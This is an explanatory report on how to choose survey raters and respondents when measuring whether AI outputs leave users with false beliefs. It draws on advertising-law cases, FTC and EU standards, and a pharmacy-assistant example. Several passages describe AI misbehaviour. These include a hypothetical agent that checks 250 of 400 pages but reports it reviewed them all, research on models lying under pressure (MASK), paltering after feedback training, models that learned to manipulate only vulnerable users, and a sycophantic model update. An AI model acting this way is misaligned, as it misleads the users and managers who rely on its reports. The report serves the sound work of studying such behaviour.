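# Choosing Raters and Respondents When Measuring Whether AI Outputs Mislead Users

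## What counts as misleading, and how raters differ from respondents

Developers, buyers and regulators of AI systems sometimes need to know how often a system's answers leave people believing something untrue. They cannot learn this from the text alone, because two people can read the same answer and form different beliefs. An evaluator has to show the answers to people, and the measured rate depends on who those people are and what the evaluator asks them.

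Advertising researchers faced this problem decades ago. Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981), in *Identifying Misleading Advertising*, complained that their colleagues had not agreed on a broadly applicable definition of misleadingness or a procedure for identifying it. They proposed relying only on measured consumer beliefs. Under their definition, an advertisement is misleading if people exposed to it hold more false beliefs than a comparison group does. They tested the procedure on ten advertisements that had already been accused of misleading consumers. Two increased false beliefs. Four more were "exploitively" misleading, meaning that they took advantage of a false belief consumers already held. For the remaining four, the measured beliefs did not support the accusation.

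### Output, reader and fact

An output misleads a reader about a fact when reading it leaves them with a false belief about that fact. People often call a text misleading without mentioning a reader, but they usually have one in mind.

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain's AI assistant tells a customer that a herbal supplement "has no serious side effects in healthy adults". This is true, but the supplement can cause bleeding in people who take blood thinners. A customer who takes blood thinners and thinks of himself as healthy is misled if he reads the answer and concludes that the supplement is safe for him. Another customer, who takes no medicines, reads the same answer and correctly concludes that the supplement is safe for her.

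The chain's customers are the end users, who read the assistant's answers and may act on them. Its buying team are the purchasers, who decide whether to license the assistant and may never ask it about their own health. Its pharmacists are domain experts, with recognised training in the subject. A pharmacist would probably read "in healthy adults" as a limit on the claim and supply the missing warning from memory. A member of the buying team who looks through sample answers might form no belief about the supplement, only a belief that the assistant gets its facts right.

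Falsehood is a separate matter, because whether a sentence is true depends on the sentence and the world, not on the reader. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the word *paltering* for presenting literally true statements with the intent to mislead, as when an assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. They had evaluators in a simulated marketplace rely on an assistant to choose among products, and measured how much each kind of evasive language lowered the value of those choices. At first, paltering and unsupported claims did similar damage (coefficients of −0.49 and −0.58 on the value of the choice). After training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly, paltering did more damage than unsupported claims (−0.89 against −0.53). The models were small Llama systems, now several generations old, so the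 sizes of these effects may not carry over.

Messages that people write can also mislead without being false. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, assembled 2,216 public messages that professional fact-checkers had examined, and defined misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its statements are literally true. One post in the paper accurately reports changes in a United States poverty measure, but encourages readers to credit one president with the fall and blame the next for the rise, and says little about the pandemic or the temporary relief programmes that came with it. Among the 2,052 messages to which the annotators assigned a mechanism, about 16 per cent involved fabrication or alteration, 24.8 per cent unsupported inference, 22.8 per cent exaggeration and 17.6 per cent omission. Fact-checkers choose disputed claims,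 so these shares describe what reaches fact-checkers, not public speech in general, let alone AI outputs.

A false sentence can fail to mislead. If the pharmacy assistant claimed that the supplement reverses ageing, many customers would not believe it and so would not be misled. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) raises the possibility that AI persuasion might favour true claims, even when the model is allowed to lie, partly because people can identify its falsehoods. As the title suggests, though, people can't be relied on to identify them.

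### Two jobs for the people in a study

A *rater* reads an output and judges whether it would mislead someone. A *respondent* reads an output and then answers questions about its subject. The evaluator compares the beliefs shown in those answers with a reference answer, a statement of what is true.

Whether someone is a rater or a respondent depends on the question they are asked, whatever their job or training. A customer who is shown the supplement answer is a rater if the evaluator asks, "Is this answer misleading?", and a respondent if the evaluator asks, "Can someone on blood thinners safely take this supplement?" A pharmacist who answers the second question is also a respondent, but their answer reveals little about customers. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) used lay people as raters. Participants from Prolific, an online panel, marked which behaviours appeared in emotional-support replies,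 and the researchers compared the majority votes with the judgements of two experts.

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, warns against treating such tasks as interchangeable. It says that an expert who rates a legal analysis, an end user who reports satisfaction and a crowdworker who compares two chatbot answers are making different kinds of measurement. It adds that user satisfaction may be a valid measure of perceived helpfulness but an invalid measure of factual accuracy. This problem is especially awkward for misleading outputs, because people who know that a belief is false no longer hold it. The customer on blood thinners who now thinks the supplement is safe may well call the answer clear and helpful. If asked whether it misled him, he would confidently say no. The evaluator instead has to ask what he believes about the supplement and then check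 whether that belief is true.

Raters have a different difficulty. Being asked "Is this misleading?" makes them warier than an ordinary customer, and to answer usefully they have to predict how other people will read the text. A pharmacist who has spent years correcting customers' misunderstandings may predict this very well, but the way to find out is to compare the predictions with what respondents actually believe.

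A study can blur the difference between raters and respondents when it describes raters' labels in terms of readers. Yi's dataset records a "likely reader interpretation" for every message. A language model proposed these labels from the evidence in fact-checking articles, human annotators checked and corrected them, and an adjudicator settled the hard cases. This process did not include asking readers what they had concluded. Yi then gave five AI models a short version of each message and its context and had them predict the interpretation. Between 84 and 97 per cent of the predictions, depending on the model, matched the reference label in full. These figures measure agreement between raters, and some of that agreement may reflect habits that language models share, since a model drafted the reference labels. Yi describes the labels as reference annotations that cannot represent every possible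 reader's response.

Human raters do not necessarily agree with one another either. Liang and colleagues checked their labels for paltering and other evasive language in two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants. Agreement between participants was very low, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the task being subjective. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement might arise because raters have different readers in mind. If nobody tells them which reader to consider, one may picture a careful shopper and another a hurried one, and both may be right about the reader they picture.

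### The misled rate

Respondents' answers can be turned into a number. The *misled rate* is the share of people in a stated population who hold a stated false belief after seeing an output:

misled rate = (people who hold the false belief after seeing the output) ÷ (people who saw the output)

Both counts cover the same population, and the fraction has no definite value unless that population is named. An evaluator may find that the supplement answer misleads almost no pharmacists but a large share of customers taking blood thinners, and both rates can be correct. A press release that gave either rate as the share of "people" the assistant misleads would omit the population, which readers need to interpret the rate.

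The evaluator also has to word the belief carefully, because the wording affects who belongs in the population. "This supplement is safe for me" is false for the customer on blood thinners but true for most other customers, so an evaluator who counted everyone who agreed with it would score correct beliefs as errors. The evaluator could reasonably keep that wording and survey only customers who take blood thinners, or survey all customers with a statement that is false whoever believes it, such as "People on blood thinners can safely take this supplement". With the second wording, the survey also covers a healthy customer who is buying the supplement for her father, who takes blood thinners. The answer has left her with a false belief that could hurt him.

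The misled rate measures what people believe after seeing an output, whether or not the output caused the belief. Some customers may have thought the supplement was safe with blood thinners before they opened the assistant. This is why Russo and colleagues needed a comparison group, and why evaluators of AI systems use control outputs.

### Definitions based on the system's aims

Another approach focuses on the deceiver. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* describes a traditional view in which a person deceives others only by intending to mislead them, and causing a false belief inadvertently counts only as misleading them. The paper disputes this view and argues that people sometimes deceive even when they intend not to mislead. But the traditional view appeals to researchers who study AI systems because, if deception depends on what a system aims at or knows, they can look for it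 without recruiting any readers.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test on these lines. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that a receiver accept it as true. They first raise a fact in a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find out what the model believes and whether its answers are consistent. The test counts a lie when the model makes a definite statement under pressure that contradicts a consistent belief. They do not check for intent separately, but they write scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly deceive somebody. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, lied in 44.5 per cent of the test scenarios, but nobody knows how many people would have believed the lies.

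The benchmark separates honesty from accuracy. A model that has a false belief and reports it faithfully is inaccurate, but it is not lying. A survey of customers could not draw this valuable distinction, because customers see only the answer. But Ren and colleagues test only for explicit falsehoods and leave out deception by omission, so the benchmark does not cover the pharmacy assistant's answer. That answer is true and presumably matches what the assistant "believes" about healthy adults, but it still leaves the customer on blood thinners with the wrong idea.

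Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index also doesn't involve an audience, and it can register indifference to the truth as well as lying. It compares *p*, the probability a model assigns internally to a statement being true, with *y*, which is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* across many statements. It is near 0 when the model's claims closely follow its beliefs or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would, and near 1 when its claims have almost nothing to do with its beliefs. In the marketplace experiment, training on human feedback raised the index by 0.285. The trained model was not much more confused about the products, but its claims followed what it knew less closely. That finding would help a developer decide what to fix, but the index doesn't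 measure how many shoppers ended up with a false belief.

Some definitions depend on how the audience responds but don't require intent. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to form a belief out of line with the system's own belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action brings the system an actual or potential benefit. This differs from the definition of misleading used above because it compares the receiver's belief with the system's belief and not with the facts, so in principle a system with mistaken beliefs could deceive someone into believing the truth. It also excludes errors that don't benefit the system. Chen and colleagues therefore separate deception from hallucination, in which a model produces unfounded content because it lacks the knowledge or ability to do better. To tell a strategy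 from an accident, they propose checking whether the signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the system grows, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what receivers believe and do.

An evaluator could apply those checks to the pharmacy assistant, for example by testing whether it leaves out warnings about blood thinners more often when it has a reason to sell the supplement. If it does, the chain has a problem other than a gap in the assistant's knowledge. Chen and colleagues recommend better data and calibration for hallucination, and adversarial testing and governance measures for deception. Definitions based on the system's aims or knowledge can therefore help evaluators decide whether the system deceives and, if so, how to respond.

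A system's intentions do not determine how many people end up with false beliefs. A customer who takes a supplement with blood thinners runs the same risk whether the system left out the warning as a sales tactic or by oversight. A system can also try to mislead and fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the question of whether lying is always a form of deceiving, but the answer does not affect the misled rate, because a lie that nobody believes adds nobody to the count. A low misled rate therefore does not prove that a system is honest. It may have told a lie that the pharmacists in the sample recognised but that customers outside the sample would have believed.

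## Choosing the population: users, purchasers and others who rely on the output

If an evaluator surveys pharmacists when customers are the ones at risk, the survey measures the wrong group's beliefs, however carefully it is run. American courts have dealt with this mistake for decades. Companies that sue competitors for misleading advertising or for imitating a trademark often submit a survey as evidence, and the other side often objects that it asked the wrong people. Most of these suits rely on the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. The trademark cases concern false beliefs about who made or approved a product, but they raise the same problem of whom to ask.

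### How courts define the universe

*Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of a manual for federal judges, treats choosing the *universe* as one of the first steps in designing a survey. The universe, or target population, is everyone whose characteristics or perceptions the survey is meant to represent, and it depends on the dispute. If a defendant wants to move a trial because local people are hostile, the universe is everyone in the community who could serve on the jury. In a trademark case, it may be everyone who has bought or might buy that kind of product. The choice matters because people outside the universe may answer differently. For example, people who are thinking of buying a product may know more about it than people who aren't.

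In disputes over a misleading message, courts start with the person the message addresses. A 1976 decision quoted in the 2011 edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* describes the court's own reaction as "at best not determinative and at worst irrelevant". Judge Frank made a similar complaint in a 1948 dissent, in a case where the magazine *Seventeen* objected to a line of "Miss Seventeen" girdles. He noted that no judge on the case was, or resembled, a teenage girl or the mother or sister of one. Without a test of how girls and women reacted, he thought, the trial judge's finding was "nothing but a surmise, a conjecture, a guess". Developers who read their own system's answers and decide that nobody would misunderstand them are in much the same position as that trial judge.

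A message's audience may not be the product's users. *Merck Eprova AG v. Brookstone Pharmaceuticals, LLC* (2013) concerned folate, a B vitamin that manufacturers put in prenatal supplements. Merck made a chemically pure form. A competitor, Acella, sold a cheaper mixture of that form and a synthetic one, but its labels named only the pure form. Pharmaceutical databases linked products whose labels listed matching ingredients, and pharmacists used the links to decide whether to substitute a cheaper product for the one prescribed. The labels' audience was therefore pharmacists and physicians, and Merck surveyed those two groups, not the patients who took the vitamins.

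One of Merck's surveys showed some pharmacists the real label and others a control label that named the mixture. Of those shown the real label, 45 per cent said the ingredient was substantially pure, compared with 24 per cent of those shown the control. The difference of 21 percentage points is a *net misled rate*, which is the misled rate after the tested output minus the rate after a control output. Among physicians the net rate was 11 points (37 minus 26), a difference between the professions that pooling them would have hidden.

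A second survey asked pharmacists about substituting one product for another, a decision they make in their work. Based on the labels, 45.3 per cent judged Acella's products an appropriate substitute for one brand. Only 10 per cent judged a mixture an appropriate substitute without first contacting the prescribing physician. Sullivan found that the labels were misleading but not literally false, because they could be read as naming only the active ingredient.

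### Surveys that asked the wrong people

Respondents can seem plausible and still be the wrong people to survey. *Kwan Software Engineering, Inc. v. Foray Technologies, LLC* (N.D. Cal. 2014) involved two companies that sold software police departments use to store photographs and other digital evidence. Kwan accused Foray of making misleading claims, including that its software authenticated evidence. Kwan's expert surveyed law-enforcement staff who used photographs at work. She defended surveying users rather than purchasers by arguing that departments buy the software for its users.

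The court was not persuaded that the respondents were potential users, since the expert had reported that most were unfamiliar with such software. It gave more weight to Kwan's failure to show that they were potential purchasers or would see Foray's claims, which appeared in bids, direct emails and trade-show displays. The survey was Kwan's only evidence that the claims were likely to mislead, so that part of its case failed. An evaluator can apply this decision by checking whether respondents would see the message and whether a false belief could change a decision they make.

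It is also a mistake to test a message meant for the trade on the general public. HBO and Showtime sold their television channels mainly to cable operators, who sold them on to subscribers, and Showtime launched a new slogan at an industry trade show in 1987. Diamond and colleagues cite that year's ruling in *Home Box Office v. Showtime/The Movie Channel*, which an appeals court later vacated in part, for the rule that a survey of how the trade responds to an advertisement should sample people in the trade, not consumers. They also cite *Varner v. Dometic*, in which a court excluded a consumer survey because the refrigerators in question went to manufacturers and dealers, not directly to consumers. An evaluator would still have to survey refrigerator owners to find out whether they understand a safety warning on the door.

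The survey in *Warner Bros., Inc. v. Gay Toys, Inc.* (Knapp, 1981) questioned children who used a toy, not the parents who bought it. Interviewers at a Long Island shopping mall showed 102 children aged 6 to 12 an orange toy car almost identical to one in Warner's television series *The Dukes of Hazzard*, and 82 of them connected it with the series. Diamond and colleagues use the case as an example of a badly chosen survey population, but the trial judge, Knapp, objected as much to the questions. He accepted that many children recognised the car, but noted that interviewers had not asked whether the children thought Warner had made or approved it, and that nothing in the survey suggested purchasers thought so. He refused Warner a preliminary injunction.

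Three months later the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed him in its own *Warner Bros., Inc. v. Gay Toys, Inc* (1981). It found that confusion was likely and that Gay Toys had copied the car to profit from the series, so Warner won despite its survey. An evaluator who surveys the wrong people still doesn't know the misled rate, which may be high. In a dispute before the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut over two drawing toys, Magna Doodle and Doodle Pro, one side's expert instead surveyed 232 potential purchasers of such a toy.

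Courts sometimes accept evidence from salespeople about whether consumers are likely to be confused. Diamond and colleagues describe *Lon Tai Shing v. Koch & Lowy* (1990), in which a researcher posed as a customer and asked salespeople in lighting shops about a lamp. Some of them misstated who made it. The judge was willing to infer that consumers were likely to be confused, because shoppers would probably rely on what the salespeople told them. It did not matter whether the salespeople knew they were wrong. The researcher had recorded what they said to a customer, and a shopper who trusts a false statement will be misled even if the salesperson knows the truth.

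### Listing the people an AI output reaches

An evaluator of an AI system can turn these cases into a procedure. It begins with the claim under test: the output or type of output, the false belief it might cause, and the decision that belief might affect. The evaluator then lists everyone who:

- sees the output;
- acts on it;
- pays for the system;
- receives the output second-hand, such as a patient whose doctor repeats it.

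Users, purchasers and others who rely on an AI's output can be overlapping groups. For each group, the evaluator works out what its members see or hear and which of their decisions a false belief could change. A group belongs in the target population if a claim in the output reaches its members and could affect what they do. If several groups qualify, the evaluator should report the rate at which each is misled. The list from which the evaluator draws respondents may leave out some members of the target population, which is called coverage error.

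Purchasers see a vendor's demonstration, while users see the system's daily answers. The legal cases support treating these two audiences separately. Arnold & Porter's *Not Just for Consumers* (2011) reports that courts were increasingly willing to apply false-advertising law to letters, emails and slides directed at business buyers. An evaluator can treat a slide about an AI system's accuracy as a separate message with its own audience.

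Applied to the pharmacy chain's medicine assistant, the procedure gives the following list.

| Group | What reaches them | False belief to test | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who ask the assistant | Its daily answers | People on blood thinners can safely take this supplement | Whether to take the supplement or buy it for someone |
| The buying team | The vendor's demonstration and bid | The assistant always warns about interactions with other medicines | Whether to license the assistant |
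| Pharmacists who consult it at the counter | Its answers, on a work screen | People on blood thinners can safely take this supplement | What to tell customers |
| People who hear the answer from someone else | A spoken or shortened version | People on blood thinners can safely take this supplement | Whether to take the supplement |

The customers are the obvious group to survey about the supplement answer. They include people who buy for someone else, such as the woman whose father takes blood thinners.

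The buying team needs a separate test. Suppose the vendor demonstrates the assistant with twenty questions about medicines, chosen so that every answer includes a suitable warning. The team may conclude that the assistant always gives one. Customers never saw the demonstration, so asking them what it conveyed would repeat Kwan's mistake. It is probably more tempting to make the opposite error, where the team understands the supplement answer correctly and concludes that customers will too. One chain's buying team might have only six members, so a vendor measuring how often its demonstration misleads purchasers would have to include buyers from other chains.

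The pharmacists can pass on an answer without being misled by it. Suppose 100 pharmacists read the supplement answer and each advises one customer who takes blood thinners. Only five pharmacists conclude that the combination is safe, but 30, including those five, repeat the answer without a warning. If half of those 30 customers conclude that they can take the supplement, the answer has misled 15 customers second-hand. A survey of the pharmacists' beliefs would measure a misled rate of 5 per cent and leave out those 15 customers.

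A doctor who asks the assistant about the supplement creates a similar difficulty. She may tell a patient, "It's fine for healthy adults", which is shorter than the written answer and carries her authority. Showing patients the written answer would test something they never received. The evaluator could instead follow the researcher in *Lon Tai Shing* and record what doctors tell a patient after reading the answer. A second group of respondents, made up of patients, could then hear those words and answer questions about the supplement.

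### When the buyer, the user and the reader are different people

Employers often buy AI systems for their employees. If the pharmacy chain licenses an assistant for its counter staff, head office reads the vendor's bid. The staff read the assistant's answers all day but may have no say in which product they use. Kwan's expert argued that purchasers buy software for its users. That argument failed because the disputed claims had appeared in bids and other sales material, but it would be a good reason to survey staff about an assistant's daily answers. Some employers also have staff try a system before buying it. Those staff help make the purchasing decision, so they also belong in a test of the vendor's demonstration.

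Families can divide the roles in the same way. A thirteen-year-old might use her father's account to ask the pharmacy assistant whether she can take two cold remedies together. Her belief matters most for that answer, because she may swallow the tablets before he knows. His belief matters for a claim such as "the family plan does not give medicine advice to children", since that may be why he pays for it. If she asks him to buy the second remedy and repeats what the assistant told her, he also receives the answer second-hand.

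Children need different survey questions. Diamond and colleagues advise against asking very young children about sponsorship or licensing, which are unfamiliar to them, and say that both the concepts and the wording should suit the child's age. An evaluator could ask the girl, "Would it be all right to take both of these today?" instead of asking whether the assistant checks for drug interactions. The first question suits her better and is closer to the decision she faces.

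AI agents carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, so the person who reads the result may not have seen the work. Suppose a manager at the chain asks an agent to check 400 product pages for missing warnings. The agent checks 250 and reports, "I reviewed the product pages and added the missing warnings." The manager concludes that all 400 pages are safe to publish. The target population is managers who receive such reports and act on them. An engineer who watched the agent work would know that it had not checked the other 150 pages, so the report would be unlikely to mislead him.

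The respondents should also see what managers normally see. In *Kwan*, the court noted that a survey may be inadmissible if it fails to approximate actual marketplace conditions. If managers usually get only the report, giving respondents the agent's full activity log would make the misled rate look lower than it is at work. If managers can open the log but rarely do, respondents should be able to open it too, but should not be told to read it. The manager may forward a summary to the chain's safety committee, whose members receive the claim second-hand. If another AI system reads the report first, the evaluator has to follow the claim until it reaches a person, because the misled rate counts people's beliefs.

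### Where the comparison with advertising is weak

An AI assistant writes a new answer for each person who asks, so one answer may reach only a single customer, whereas an advertiser usually writes one message for many people. The rate at which answers mislead people therefore only makes sense for a type of answer and the people who would receive it. The customer's question helps to determine who those people are. For example, a customer who mentions that he takes blood thinners may get a clear warning, while one who asks only about side effects may not. If the evaluator showed the answer without the warning to the customer who mentioned blood thinners, the test would measure an exchange that might never have happened.

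An evaluator could recruit people with real questions and let them ask the assistant in their own words. This would be closer to ordinary use, but respondents would read different answers, which would make it harder to tell whether differences in their beliefs came from the people or the text. Showing everyone the same answer solves that problem but is less realistic. Evaluators who use a fixed answer should at least choose respondents who might have asked the question it answers.

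The law may not treat a single answer to one customer as advertising. Kelley Drye's *Can Targeted Pitches Be False Advertising* (2011) describes a federal court ruling that a single in-person sales pitch to the United States Army was not commercial advertising. In *Merck*, Sullivan looked for an organised campaign to penetrate the relevant market. But an assistant may give thousands of customers much the same answer, and an evaluator can survey those customers whether or not a court would call the answer an advertisement.

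Courts can also sometimes presume that customers were misled, which evaluators should avoid doing. Sullivan held that Acella had deceived its customers so deliberately that he could presume they were misled, even without Merck's surveys. That presumption may be fair to a plaintiff, but it doesn't measure what share of customers were misled.

Advertisers choose their audience, and the legal test in *Merck* refers to the "intended audience", but an AI assistant may answer anyone who opens it. If the vendor says the pharmacy assistant is for health professionals but patients ask most of the questions, a test of its daily answers has to include patients.

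The *Kwan* court also required the deception to be likely to influence a decision to buy. That requirement suits a dispute between competitors over lost sales, but it is too narrow for the pharmacy chain. A customer who already has the supplement might ask the assistant about it, buy nothing, and take it with her blood thinner.

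## Typical users and users who are more easily misled

A pharmacy chain that surveys its customers still has to decide which customers' understanding determines whether an answer is misleading. Most may understand an answer correctly while a few misunderstand it, perhaps because they are ill, very young or unusually trusting. Consumer law in the United States and the European Union uses a typical person as the standard, with exceptions for certain groups.

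### The reasonable consumer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning it could affect their choices. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out that the FTC doesn't have to show that the practice deceived any particular consumer.

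Older decisions protected far more credulous people. In *Gelb v. FTC* (1944), an appeals court upheld an order against the claim that a dye coloured hair permanently, although the judges doubted that anyone would expect it to colour hair that had not yet grown. By 1963 the FTC had changed its approach. In *Heinz W. Kirchner*, it said that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that American bakers can still call their pastry Danish. The 1983 statement relies on this decision.

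The standard still protects some people outside the majority. If reasonable consumers interpret a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC counts a material practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, but it has not fixed a percentage. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), an appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 10 or 15 per cent of the buying public.

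The FTC applies a separate rule when a practice mainly affects or targets one group, and asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. People who are dying may be especially ready to believe in a cure, so the FTC judges an advertisement offering them one by its effect on an ordinary terminally ill person. The rule can also favour the seller, because the FTC judges a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know.

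Suppose 12 per cent of the pharmacy chain's customers read that a supplement "has no serious side effects in healthy adults" and conclude that people on blood thinners can safely take it. A survey can establish that percentage, but not whether the customers' reading was reasonable. Someone whose heart condition is under control might reasonably think of himself as a healthy adult, but the FTC or a court would have to decide that from the wording and the circumstances.

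### The average consumer in the European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) refers to an *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Courts also consider social, cultural and linguistic factors. When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, courts consider the average member of that group, much as the FTC does.

The directive adds a rule for traders who address everyone. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, courts judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. This rule suits the pharmacy assistant better than the American rule does, because the assistant answers anybody who opens it and a pharmacy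 can foresee that some of its customers take blood thinners.

In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, 2024), Italy's competition authority had objected to a bank that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Court of Justice of the European Union kept the established definition of the average consumer, but held that it allows for the possibility that cognitive biases impair a person's decisions. It also held that offering the two products together is not automatically unfair, and that a regulator has to show that a bias is likely to distort consumers' behaviour in the particular case. By the court's reasoning about biases, a developer can't dismiss a high misled rate by saying that a perfectly careful reader would have understood.

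Neither legal standard is purely statistical. The directive's recitals state that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test" and leave national courts to judge the typical reaction. A court that finds this difficult may order a survey. In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a case about egg labelling, the Court of Justice let the national court decide what percentage of misled consumers would justify a ban. In the United States, reasonableness is also a judgement, but the significant-minority rule concerns a proportion, so survey results apply to it more directly. The misled rate is a statistic, but neither body of law supplies a threshold for it, so an evaluator who wants to call a rate acceptable has to choose a threshold and defend it.

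### What users expect of an AI system

In July 2026 the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* proposed applying the agency's deception test to companies that steer their AI systems' answers towards undisclosed aims. The statement followed a presidential order about state laws that require changes to what the order calls the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The proposal is mostly about ideology, but it depends on a claim about what ordinary users believe.

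The FTC argues that AI companies have spent years telling consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to give the best output possible within technical and resource limits. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC also infers that consumers expect this because the basic appeal of AI systems is as tools for solving problems and providing information. If a company then secretly trains a system to alter historical facts to suit the developer's views, it may deceive users who expected accuracy. The FTC would generally not object to hallucinations, because they come from the limits of the technology. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the FTC repeats that a practice can be deceptive even if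 it misleads only a "significant minority" of consumers.

To show that consumers rely on AI, the FTC cites a figure that they accept its outputs without checking the facts more than 90 per cent of the time. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, replies that this may show reliance but not what consumers expect. People who accept answers unchecked may still assume that the system balances accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC itself concedes that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that consumers will often expect this. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, agrees with the agency that Section 5 covers AI systems and that buried disclaimers are inadequate.

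The same distinction applies to the pharmacy assistant. Suppose the chain has set it to favour supplements with a high profit margin. A customer who follows its recommendation without checking may believe that it is impartial. Or she may assume that it promotes the shop's products, and follow the recommendation because the supplement is cheap. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so to find out what she expects, an evaluator would have to ask her how she thinks the assistant chooses which products to mention.

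Sayyed says that the FTC needs this kind of evidence for implied claims. The agency can rely on its own reading if a claim is reasonably clear from the face of an advertisement. Otherwise it needs evidence from outside the advertisement, such as surveys, copy tests (in which people see an advertisement and report what it conveyed) or consumer testimony. He wants that evidence for each company and each representation, because he regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as *puffery*, exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. The FTC can sometimes presume what consumers believe when a company omits information, so it might not need a survey. A survey could also help the agency, which would only have to show that a significant minority of reasonable users have the expectation.

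The 90 per cent figure is also ambiguous about which users it describes. Sayyed traces it to a *Forbes* article with the headline claim that 91 per cent of users do not fact-check AI. A share of users is different from a share of occasions. If users check 9 per cent of answers, everyone might check about one in eleven, or 9 per cent of users might check every answer and the rest none. In the second case, false answers would keep reaching the same trusting people. An evaluator would need figures for each user to tell these cases apart.

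Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed joint comments asking the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They object that the agency cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data for its account of what consumers expect, although it requires companies to substantiate their own claims. They also doubt that all consumers share one expectation. The FTC quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" and Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be safe, accurate and secure. The groups say that these are different promises and that consumers choose between them. If so, an evaluator who measures expectations should survey each product's users separately.

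Their main objection is that the First Amendment prevents the government from judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, just as it could not require newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer about ideology. They would prefer factual disclosures, possibly including the standing instructions a developer gives its model. In *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), the R Street Institute shares the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state AI laws but warns against "algorithmic speech policing at the federal level". These arguments are about what a government may do about misleading answers, so they don't constrain a developer or buyer who surveys users. The developer or buyer would still need a defensible reference answer, which some questions do not have.

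The FTC appears not to have finalised the statement by late September 2026. Comments closed on 31 July, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reports that the agency has not said when it might issue a final version. DiResta still describes it as a proposal in the business podcast *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*.

### How an average hides harm

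A survey of typical users can miss a serious problem even when every respondent belongs to the target population. Suppose the pharmacy chain has 10,000 customers, and 2 per cent of them, or 200, have just started taking a blood thinner and haven't yet learned which products to avoid. The supplement answer leaves 60 per cent of this group believing that people on blood thinners can safely take it, compared with 1 per cent of the other customers. That makes 120 misled customers in the small group and 98 in the large one, so about 2.2 per cent of all customers are misled.

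Suppose the developer rewrites the answer. The misled rate falls to 0.5 per cent among the 9,800 other customers but rises to 70 per cent among the new patients. The overall rate falls to 1.9 per cent, although the answer now misleads 20 more new patients, the people it is most likely to hurt. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would release the new version.

Training on user feedback can teach a model to mislead only the users who are vulnerable to it, even if no one intends this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking assistance. The models learned to manipulate or deceive when that earned better ratings. In one experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users were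 vulnerable, meaning they rewarded harmful responses that the others would have marked down. The models learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Adding safety training or using another model to filter the training data helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

The experiment is old by the standards of the field. The researchers chose the 2 per cent figure, so it isn't an estimate of how many real users are vulnerable, and the simulated users may have been easier to recognise than real ones. The experiment does show that a system can treat a small group differently even if its developer never told it to.

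Later evidence from real products is less direct. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users, but the episode shows that a model can have a problem even when its average ratings are favourable.

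Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for rare cases in which the assistant might be undermining users' judgement, for example by confirming a distorted view of reality. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgement, so a developer who looked for the problem among poorly rated conversations would tend to miss it. The figures describe potential harm, because the study did not survey users' beliefs.

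### Finding enough members of a rare group

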